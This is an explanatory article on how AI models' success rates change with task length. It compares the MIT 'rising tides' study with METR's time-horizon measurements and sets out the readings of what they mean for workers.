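"Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" therefore concludes that workers are likely to see change coming. Mertens told Murray that a crashing wave suddenly knocks over a few people on a beach, whereas a rising tide is "water rising around everyone, step by step", which he thinks "gives us time".

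The argument depends on AI succeeding at tasks part of the time. By the study's equation, the best models in spring 2024 already produced acceptable answers to about half of the tasks that take a person 24 hours. People who tried AI on such work then would have found it usable surprisingly often, and more often the following year, which would have warned them long before it became reliable. But they would have had to keep trying newer models, and someone who dismissed AI after one bad answer in 2024 could still be surprised.

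"Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" doesn't claim that gradual change protects anyone. The researchers found that long tasks are only a little safer than short ones. Even in Legal, the job family with the lowest success rate, about half the answers were good enough to use without edits. Murray notes that some fields will probably have longer to adapt than others, but the researchers found no large group of text-based tasks that AI consistently fails. The tasks most clearly sheltered from AI are among those they left out, including 7,018 O\*NET tasks where, by GPT-4's estimate, a chatbot would save little or no time.

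## The crashing-wave view: AI masters tasks in sudden steps

Mertens and colleagues trace what they call the crashing-waves view to arguments about compounding error made in 2023 by the computer scientists Nouha Dziri and Yann LeCun. They also count METR's results as evidence for this view. Other researchers have argued that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow larger. Accepting one of these arguments doesn't require accepting the others, and few of the people who made them have predicted sudden change in ordinary jobs.

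### How small errors compound

Suppose that a task has *n* steps and that one wrong step ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, its chance of finishing the task is

$$P = p^{n}$$

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If its accuracy at each step rises to 99.9%, it will finish 90% of the time. Someone who used the model for single steps would barely notice the improvement, even though the model would have gone from usually failing 100-step tasks to usually completing them.

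| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | under 0.01% |

The better model gains little on 10-step tasks, which the old model could mostly do, and nothing useful on 10,000-step tasks. Nearly all of the improvement is on tasks of intermediate length, which is the crashing-wave pattern.

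The number of steps at which a model succeeds half the time is

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate per step therefore doubles the length of task that a model can manage. In 2023 the formula was mainly a reason to doubt LLMs, because it made long tasks look hopeless for any model that slips now and then. But it also implies that long tasks become feasible quickly once the error rate starts to fall. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, cite work by Sinha and colleagues showing that even shrinking gains in accuracy per step can compound into exponential growth in task length.

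The weak point is the assumption that every mistake ruins the task and is independent of the others. A programmer who makes a mistake usually sees an error message and fixes it, and an AI system that can run its own code may do the same. Mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which this happened to models that answered without first reasoning at length, while Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate through 100 turns in its "thinking" mode. Real success rates could therefore fall faster or more slowly than *p*ⁿ, so they have to be measured.

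### METR's time horizon

METR's study provided such a measurement, although it was meant to track how capable AI was becoming, partly out of concern about dangerous uses. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single actions that take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems that the researchers rated at eight hours each.

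| Example task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster | 8 hours |

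METR timed people doing most of the tasks, whereas the MIT graders only estimated how long a task would take. The timings come from more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 21 tasks without human attempts, the researchers used their own estimates.

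Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, working as an agent that could use software tools and react to what happened over many steps. Scoring was automatic, and the researchers converted partial scores into a pass or fail by setting a threshold at human performance.

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of the kind that Mertens and colleagues later used:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t)$$

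Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *β* is the steepness of that model's curve, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is the task duration at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). Over that period it doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The latest models were above that trend, which may mean progress sped up in 2024.

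Success fell considerably as tasks got longer, though less sharply than the compounding formula predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but the 80% horizons would be only about three times shorter if success followed *p*ⁿ exactly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which examines whether METR's agents fit that kind of decay, also notes the wide gap.

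Recovery from mistakes may explain part of the difference. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 only twice. o1's most common failure was giving up too early, which it did 16 times, though the tasks it failed were also harder. So the horizon grew partly because models got better at noticing their mistakes, and not only because they made fewer of them per step.

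### Faster growth in 2026

By early 2026 the horizon was growing faster than people at METR had expected. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, predicted in January that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after it and reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) called the forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. This is some evidence for the crashing-wave view, since even a specialist who was watching closely had less warning than expected. It is weak evidence about the size of the jump, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

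In November METR published results on a larger set of tasks, some of them much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present these results as evidence about AI's ability to speed up AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

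METR's data suggest that AI would take more than a year to go from 20% to 80% success on a given task, even at the faster pace of 3.6 months per doubling. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, METR's symmetrical curve makes the 20% horizon four to six times longer than the 50% horizon. For a task to go from 20% success to 80%, the 50% horizon must then grow 16- to 36-fold, which takes four to five doublings. That would take 28 to 36 months at the original pace. At the faster pace it would take 14 to 19 months, if the curves are still about as steep as in 2025.

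The November results also show that AI did worse on work without an easily checked answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and gets rewarded for success. This works best when a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. If this explains the gap, rapid progress on METR's checkable tasks doesn't show that AI will improve equally fast at a manager's or a teacher's work.

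### The limits of a time horizon

Nine months after the paper came out, one of its main authors warned in a note for METR against several common misreadings of the chart. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI works alone for four hours, because it usually finishes much faster than a person would. Nor does it mean that people can hand over every task shorter than four hours. The horizon marks a success rate of only 50%, and some tasks need 98% or more to be worth automating.

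Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. An AI with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but the remaining problems may be more complicated and take a person longer to solve. The author says that to measure how much time AI saves, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves.

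Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. A follow-up study found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. In some collections of tasks, length may not predict success at all. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with whether a model could do it. The note discussing this result leaves it unexplained.

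METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained and need no collaboration, whereas projects that last months usually need it. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The time a task takes a human also depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

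Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the distance from real work is very large. At 80% success, the horizons Naam cites as extrapolations of METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

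METR's curve assumes that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time their length doubles. In another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs fairly steadily outside that range. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a better model should improve on short and longer tasks at about the same time, so even METR's data look partly like a rising tide.

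### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The dispute over sudden abilities is about what happens as models grow larger, not as tasks grow longer. According to Mertens and colleagues, researchers including Jason Wei argued in 2022 that some abilities can appear abruptly as models grow and are hard to predict from smaller ones. If that were generally true, even a test of today's models on many tasks would be little help in predicting what the next generation could do.

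Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the scoring could produce at least some of these jumps. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives no credit unless every digit is right. As accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. On a chart of fully correct answers, the model seems to learn arithmetic suddenly, although a chart of correct digits would show steady improvement.

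The arithmetic is the same as for compounding error, with digits in place of steps, so a score can jump suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more broadly that scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. A small rise in a score might be a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

The all-or-nothing score may be the right one for people who need the number, though. A restaurant bill with one wrong digit is wrong, and customers don't care how many other digits are correct. In this kind of work, steady improvement can still look sudden to people who use the result.

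But all-or-nothing scoring doesn't always create a wave. The MIT study also turns each grade into a pass or a fail, yet its curve is nearly flat. So the scoring method can't fully explain why some results look like waves and others like tides.

### Whether the growth is exponential

Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania accept METR's measurements but dispute the trend line fitted to them. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Such a curve rises faster and faster until a midpoint, then levels off. The best fit put the midpoint on 6 June 2025, so by that estimate growth had already begun to slow.

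The S-curve fit the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. They chose their curve to minimise this error, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. The S-curve also has one more adjustable parameter, and neither curve was tested on models it hadn't been fitted to.

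Their more elaborate explanation splits a model's ability into a part that comes from the base model, which improves with more data and greater size, and a part that comes from the training to reason step by step that OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the horizon depends on their product. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, can look exponential for a while and then level off after the last one passes its midpoint. On this account, the long exponential trend is a series of separate advances, and it will continue only if new ones keep arriving.

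Later results count against an early plateau. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes shortly before the simple curve's midpoint in June 2025, so that curve should have levelled off at roughly four hours. Opus 4.6 passed that within a year, even at the low end of its confidence interval. The two-part version stayed close to METR's forecast until about July 2026 and then flattened, but METR's November results show no slowdown. Ge and colleagues had offered their curves as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and thought continued exponential growth was also plausible.

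They disagree with METR about pace. They use the same kind of success curve for each model, so the curve would stay as steep as before if progress plateaued. The wave would stop, with AI able to do most tasks below a certain length and few of those far above it.

### Who expects abrupt change at work

Many people treat METR's chart as a measure of how many jobs AI could displace, although The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure this. According to The Star, some chief executives have radically changed their strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts in which researchers, engineers and businesspeople present the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

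Kwa and colleagues made the narrower prediction that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI could within five years automate many software tasks that take a person a month. They did not say how suddenly employers would act on that.

Some forecasters expect abrupt change, at least in AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from a METR estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by some point in 2027, an AI company would probably rather rely on AIs alone to do its research than on the best human team working without AI.

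Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that a moderate rise in a general index of AI capability recently led to a large rise in the amount of research work that AI could do. This pattern is closer to a crashing wave. If other occupations have similar thresholds, a modest improvement in AI could change them quickly too.

However, AI research has a feedback loop that other occupations, such as teaching, lack. When AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and can speed up the research further. Davidson also thinks that a shortage of computing power for experiments could interrupt the loop, and calls a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable".

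## Three readings of the findings

Several well-known people had predicted mass job losses before MIT FutureTech released the first version of the study in April 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI angst mutates into 'FOBO' as Fear of Becoming Obsolete takes over*). Journalists presented the study as an answer to such forecasts, but their headlines disagreed about the answer. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) says a rising tide gives workers "more time to adapt". HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) has a much more alarming headline, though its text describes smooth and predictable progress.

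Some readers find the results reassuring, some take them as a warning, and some doubt that we can learn much about real work from the success rates. A reader can hold more than one of these views, and the MIT researchers have voiced all three.

### Reassurance: there is time to prepare

The reassuring argument runs as follows:

1. AI improves gradually, and at most tasks at once.
2. Workers can therefore watch it getting better at their own tasks before it is good enough to replace them.
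3. Near-perfect work is still years away, which matters most in jobs where mistakes are costly.
4. So workers, employers and governments have time to adapt.

Mertens and colleagues wrote in April of "a window for worker adjustment", and Krass calls the pattern "ultimately good news". In an interview with the podcaster Ben Lorica, *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026), Thompson gave another reason for calm, which is that companies adopt AI more slowly than it improves. Startup Fortune's *MIT Research* (2026) says more bluntly that "the panic selling of career plans can probably stop."

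Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative*, also from April, attributes a stronger claim to the researchers, that AI will change how people work but won't replace them "en masse". The study didn't measure or forecast employment, so it can't support that claim. A technology trade association was more careful on its policy blog, Project DISCO, saying that AI would probably change jobs rather than end them "on a sudden, mass scale". The word "sudden" matters because a rising tide could still bring large job losses over ten years. The blog's more hopeful claims, about higher wages and new careers, rest largely on other research.

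MIT FutureTech contrasted its results with another of Amodei's predictions, that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027. The prediction is about when AI will reach a certain level, while the study's main finding is about how evenly AI improves across tasks. Amodei could therefore be right even if AI improves evenly, as long as it improves fast enough.

The last step of the argument also assumes that people will use the time they have, but a few years' notice helps workers much less if their employers do nothing with it. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the non-profit JFF in which only about a third of workers said their employer provides adequate training or guidance on AI, nearly ten percentage points fewer than in 2024.

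### Warning: there is little shelter

People who read the study as a warning start from the same finding:

1. AI is improving quickly, with success rates rising by roughly eight to ten percentage points a year.
2. It is improving at nearly all text-based work, including long tasks.
3. So a worker who loses tasks to AI can't find much safety by moving to other text-based tasks.

Mertens and colleagues make this point themselves in the July version, alongside the reassuring one. A crashing wave would leave some tasks that AI still failed at, so someone who lost short writing tasks to AI could move to longer ones. Under a rising tide, the longer tasks are only slightly safer.

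Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the same lesson for the whole economy. "Don't let gradual fool you", Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research, adding that continued AI progress is hard to reconcile with a stable economic status quo. Clark also thought the study validated METR's broad trends, whereas MIT FutureTech announced that it "overturns" the prior view. Both descriptions are partly right, because METR and MIT FutureTech agree that AI is improving fast but disagree about how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

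The same issue of the newsletter contains some evidence against Clark's conclusion. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public mostly expected much better AI by 2030, but thought it would add only about one percentage point to economic growth. Clark admits that these forecasts are far from what people at the leading AI companies, including Clark, predict, and doesn't claim to know who is right.

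Lichtenberg's article combines the warning with the reassurance, describing AI's progress as a "slow, rising flood" and saying that workers' fear of becoming obsolete "isn't irrational, it's premature". MIT News repeated the flood description on MIT's website. The newsletter Ninzaverse left out the reassurance and told readers in its title that their jobs aren't as safe as they think.

The third step of the warning is the weakest, because workers can also move to tasks that aren't text-based. Mertens told Murray that many jobs include tasks language models can't do, so people and AI will probably divide the work differently. A teacher who no longer writes lesson plans could spend more time with pupils. Such a shift doesn't help people whose whole job is writing, and it assumes that employers want to pay for more of the other work.

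### Doubt: the figures overstate what AI can do at work

The sceptical argument is about what a success rate means:

1. A grade of 7 is a low bar, and about 40% of the answers in the July data still fell short of it.
2. The scenarios give the model all the information it needs, which real work seldom does.
3. If nobody knows in advance which answers are bad, someone has to check them all.
4. So the success rate exaggerates how much work AI can take over.

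The most direct criticism of the study along these lines comes from a small blog, Thinking Aides, in a post drafted with the help of AI models. *Rising Tides* argues that a "minimally sufficient" legal brief saves no time if a lawyer must verify every line. It suggests that generous grading of long tasks may have made the curve look flatter than it is. It also points out that Prolific, the website where the researchers found their graders, advertises itself to AI developers, so graders probably guessed that AI had written the answers.

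These are reasonable concerns, but the blogger also mistakenly objects that part of the dataset reflects forecasts of AI rather than its measured ability. The objection is based on GPT-4's selection of the tasks, which took upcoming technology into account, but those forecasts affected only which tasks entered the study, not the grades. The blogger otherwise praises the study's methods and accepts its numbers.

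Thinking Aides also objects to Clark's statement that a tide of automation is "appearing in most places". The statement seems fair for text-based work but too broad for work in general.

Better-known sceptics make the general case without discussing the MIT study. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, collects several of their arguments. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from reliability, which includes giving consistent results and failing in predictable ways. In their tests, reliability improved only modestly over nearly two years of rapid gains in capability. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that neither theory nor data support forecasts of extraordinary productivity growth from recent AI.

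David Autor, an economist whom Mertens and colleagues thank for comments on the study, told The Guardian in July that many people had noticed the world was changing more slowly than they had predicted, according to a notice from MIT's school of humanities and social sciences (MIT SHASS, *The AI jobs apocalypse probably isn’t coming anytime soon*, 2026). His remark describes the economy so far and leaves open whether AI's abilities or its adoption has slowed change.

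Some of the sceptics' evidence is already out of date. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, where the best AI in March 2026 matched or beat a professional on only 4.17% of projects. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Tawil also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back. Patel said he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also from November, and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

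The argument about checking holds up better, because it applies to any system that makes unpredictable mistakes. Tawil notes that even if a model is right 99% of the time, people may still have to check all of its work. Thompson and Saccocio of the MIT group similarly write that going from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step. They advise business leaders to judge AI by its full cost per task, including review and correction.

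### Where the coverage went beyond the study

Some of the disagreement comes from reports that misstated the results:

| Source | What it reported | What the April version supports |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | AI could do about 50% of text-based tasks in 2024 and 65% in 2025 | The best models succeeded about 50% and later 65% of the time on tasks of 3–4 hours |
| Axios | The study measured usable work "in real-world settings" | Workers graded written answers to scenarios written by GPT-5 |
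| Lichtenberg | Success rates rise by 15–16 percentage points a year | They rise by 8–11 points a year |
| Lichtenberg | AI's progress through the labour market is "accelerating" | A steady trend fits the success rates well |
| Ninzaverse | More than 17,000 workers judged the answers | About 17,000 gradings, made five at a time, so from at most about 3,400 workers |

Lichtenberg's figure of 15–16 points a year is close to the total rise over the study's 15 months, so the article may have reported the total as a yearly rate. The article also suggests at one point that AI will be nearly perfect within three years, but later says that near-perfect performance is "years beyond 2029". Only the later statement matches the study.

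The first error in the table is the most consequential. A 65% success rate doesn't mean a company can hand over 65% of its tasks, especially since the study left out tasks that seemed least suited to an LLM.

Journalists' mistake here is partly excusable, because Mertens and colleagues themselves wrote in April that models can do a minimally sufficient job on "roughly half to three-quarters of potential tasks presented to them". Murray, writing for MIT's business school, lists as a key finding that AI can already complete 50–75% of text-based tasks without edits. Later in the same article, Murray quotes Mertens's warning that the success rates don't mean a corresponding share of tasks "can or should be automated today".

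### The wider debate about jobs

Tawil sorts opinions about AI and employment into three camps, which partly match the three readings:

| Camp | What its members expect | Nearest reading of the MIT study |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | AI replaces a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade | Warning |
| Patient | AI displaces and assists workers gradually, over several decades or longer | Doubt, and some of the reassurance |
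| Excited | AI creates more opportunities for workers than it eliminates | The trade association's version of the reassurance |

Tawil cites preliminary results from an MIT working paper, almost certainly this study, as support for the alarmed camp. The results suggest that AI is improving at a constant rate across many kinds of real work. Three weeks earlier, Axios had used the same results to argue against alarm.

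The case for alarm has three premises, and the study addresses only the first, which is that AI will become able to do most white-collar tasks within about ten years. Steady improvement across thousands of tasks supports that premise. The other two are that employers will quickly replace people with AI and that too few new jobs will appear for the people who lose theirs. Someone can accept every number in the study and still reject those two.

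### The questions that divide the readings

Six questions separate the people who are reassured from those who are alarmed or unconvinced:

1. **Is the curve really flat?** The reassurance and the warning both assume that it is. If noisy or generous grading flattened it, AI may be improving in a way that gives workers less notice, but leaves them more places to go.
2. **Does a flat curve mean gradual change?** The reassurance needs it to, but a flat curve by itself sets no limit on how fast AI improves.
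3. **Is a 7 good enough?** If a manager can use such an answer without checking it, the success rates say a good deal about automation. If not, they mostly measure how often AI produces a helpful draft.
4. **Are the tasks realistic?** Sceptics think that real work involves missing information and other complications that a 150-word scenario leaves out.
5. **Will the trend hold?** The warning depends on success rates continuing to rise at something like their recent pace. A slowdown would give people longer to adapt, and faster progress would give them less time.
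6. **Does capability set the pace for jobs?** The alarmed camp expects employers to act soon after AI becomes able to do the work. The patient camp expects costs, habits and regulation to delay them for years, however good the models become.

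## Why the MIT curve is flatter than METR's

Task length seems to matter about four times as much in METR's data as in the MIT study. Mertens and colleagues put the slope at −0.27 for their own curve and −1.08 for METR's. If a model succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, its success rate on ten-hour tasks would be about 53% with the first slope and 34% with the second.

The curves may differ because software tasks get harder with length in a way that most office writing doesn't, or because the two groups measured success and duration differently. If the cause is measurement, a manager's or a lawyer's tasks could follow a much steeper curve than the gradings suggest.

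### Where the −1.08 comes from

Mertens and colleagues got the figure −1.08, which isn't in METR's paper, by re-estimating METR's curves in what they call an unreported check. They give the result without the calculation and don't say whether they fitted one curve to all of METR's models together.

That detail matters because pooling models of very different ability flattens a curve. Suppose that two models each have a slope of −2, but one has a time horizon of one minute and the other a horizon of 100 minutes:

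| Task duration | Weaker model | Stronger model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 10 minutes | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| 100 minutes | 2% | 50% | 26% |

The average falls much more gently than either model's own success rate. Its slope is about −1.05.

Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate slope for each model, and their models' horizons ran from two seconds to 110 minutes. They found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between −1.8 and −2.3. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a technical setting in the fitting made all the curves slightly too shallow, so the true slopes may be a little steeper. When Kwa and colleagues instead averaged over all their models, success fell by about seven percentage points with each doubling of task length. That is a slope of roughly −1,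 so the −1.08 is almost certainly a pooled figure.

The MIT slope of −0.27 is also pooled, so the two headline figures are comparable, but pooling flattened the MIT curve much less. The slope is −0.25 after allowing for differences between the 41 models and −0.31 for the frontier models, and Mertens and colleagues found no sign that individual models' curves are systematically steeper than the pooled one. Individual models therefore have slopes of about −2 in METR's data and −0.3 in the MIT data, a wider gap than the one between the headline figures.

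The slope of −2 is approximate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time horizons, disputes the 80% horizons used to estimate it, calling them "an order of magnitude off" in its title. If they were ten times shorter, the slope would be about −0.8, still far steeper than anything in the pooled MIT results.

### Very short tasks

METR's collection includes 66 tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, and models rarely fail them. GPT-4o completed 98% of these but only 30% of the main set of longer software tasks. This cluster of near-certain successes at the short end could make the whole curve look steep, and the MIT study has no comparable cluster.

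Leaving out METR's shortest tasks makes little difference to the slope. When Mertens and colleagues did this, it went from −1.08 to −0.99. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's chart, had Claude repeat the averaged calculation without the 66 tasks. The line became slightly steeper, with the drop in success per doubling going from 7.2 to 7.6 percentage points. Duration explained less of the variation between tasks (51%, down from 83%), but removing one end of the range would have this effect on almost any data.

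The two studies also differ in how well they cover long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, whereas a tenth of the MIT gradings are for tasks of 25 hours or more. METR's data therefore can't show whether success keeps falling steeply for week-long tasks. But the two studies' results also differ between half an hour and 16 hours, where both have plenty of tasks.

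### Errors in the time estimates

The MIT graders estimated how long each task would take, and some of their estimates must be badly wrong. Random errors flatten a curve because they mix up short and long tasks. If some of the "ten-hour" tasks really take two hours, models will do better on the ten-hour group than they should. (An error that doubled every estimate would only shift the curve sideways.)

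Mertens and colleagues used a simulation to test whether errors in the duration estimates could explain the flatter slope. They assumed that the true slope was METR's −1.08, then multiplied or divided the durations their graders had reported by random factors. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they call implausibly large.

The simulation sets the bar too high, however. It treats the reported durations as correct and adds errors on top of them. If the graders made errors, those errors are already in the reported durations and make them look more spread out than the true ones. With *V* for the variance of the logarithm of duration, random error shrinks the slope by roughly

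$$\frac{\beta_{\text{observed}}}{\beta_{\text{true}}} = \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

The denominator is the variance of the reported durations. Errors would have to make up three-quarters of that variance to cut the slope to a quarter of its size. Given the spread in the July data, that means a median error of about a factor of 2.4, not 5.5.

People do make errors of that size. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some coding problems that other annotators had sorted by expected duration. Four problems from the "under 15 minutes" group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two from the "one to four hours" group took between two and three hours, as expected. The annotators had greatly underestimated most of the short problems, which stretches the time scale and flattens the curve. Six problems are too few to show how common such errors are.

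Even so, errors in duration probably don't explain the whole gap. If three-quarters of the variance were error, about 80% of the MIT tasks would really take between one and seven hours, a narrow range for a collection that runs from restaurant bills to nine-month training programmes. A median error of a factor of two is more plausible, and would make the true slope about −0.5. METR's durations also contain errors, although most of the durations come from timing people, so METR's true slope is probably steeper than its estimate too.

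### Chains of dependent steps

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more important reason. Most of METR's tasks have a definite goal, and a program checks whether the AI has reached it. In the MIT scenarios, the AI mostly has to write plans, explanations and schedules, which can be acceptable in many forms.

"Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" models a task as a series of dependent steps. In this model, the curve's slope is −γ/σ, where γ is how fast the number of critical steps grows with task duration and σ is how much the number of steps a model completes varies between attempts. If σ is the same in both studies, γ is four times as large for METR's tasks as for MIT's. For example, if a METR software task that is ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps, an MIT task that is ten times as long has only 1.8 times as many.

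The other possibility is that the critical steps multiply just as fast in both studies but σ is much larger in the MIT data. With γ equal to 1, σ would have to be 3.7, and even the middle half of attempts would range from one 12,000th of the typical number of steps to 12,000 times that number. No model is that erratic, so a large σ would have to include other sources of variation, such as differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length or differences between graders.

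The paper also gives a version of the model in which fatal errors arrive over the course of a task:

$$p = e^{-C\,T^{\kappa}}$$

When κ is 1, this is the compounding-error formula in continuous form, and a model that succeeds at 68% of ten-minute tasks will succeed at only 2% of 100-minute tasks. In the MIT data, the success rate on 100-minute tasks is 62%, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.09. These answers therefore rarely fail because independent errors accumulate over the time a person would have spent on the task.

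The format of the task seems to matter more than the occupation. In April, the MIT slope for computer and mathematical occupations was −0.25, close to the average, and its margin of error rules out −1.08. It should have been steep if the subject matter were the main reason for the difference. But the MIT models only wrote about computing work, such as how to train staff on a new login system, while METR's models had to work on files, run commands and deal with the results.

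METR's own tasks don't fit the dependent-steps model well either. Kwa and colleagues point out that a single mistake is penalized in very few of them. Longer tasks may be harder for other reasons, including messiness, which covers complications such as scarce resources or a changing environment. METR's longer tasks tended to have more of these complications, and each extra one was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. The MIT scenarios, by contrast, are short and self-contained whether the task takes five minutes or a week.

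People also did worse on METR's longer tasks. The human testers' success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half, although Kwa and colleagues think that length is an underestimate because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion of METR's noisy slopes for individual models, Claude 4.5's slope now roughly matches that of the human testers. Some of the steepness may therefore come from the tasks rather than from AI. The MIT study has no equivalent check, because nobody graded answers written by people.

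### The 700-word limit

The limit on answer length could by itself produce weak chaining. On METR's tasks, a longer job generally requires an AI to do more. The MIT study sets the same limit for every task, which for the week-long leadership programme works out at fewer than 18 words per hour of human work. A model writing a two-page plan has roughly as many chances to go wrong as one writing two pages about something simple.

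A good answer to a scenario had to fit on three pages. This rule probably also excluded many long tasks that are hard because they require a lot of consistent material, such as writing a full technical manual or preparing a set of accounts.

Mertens and colleagues respond that 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so most models were not reaching the limit. This is only partly reassuring, because the prompt stated the limit and asked for a shorter answer if possible. A model that stopped at 550 words may have been following instructions. Without the limit, it might have written ten pages for the leadership programme, and a grader might have found more mistakes.

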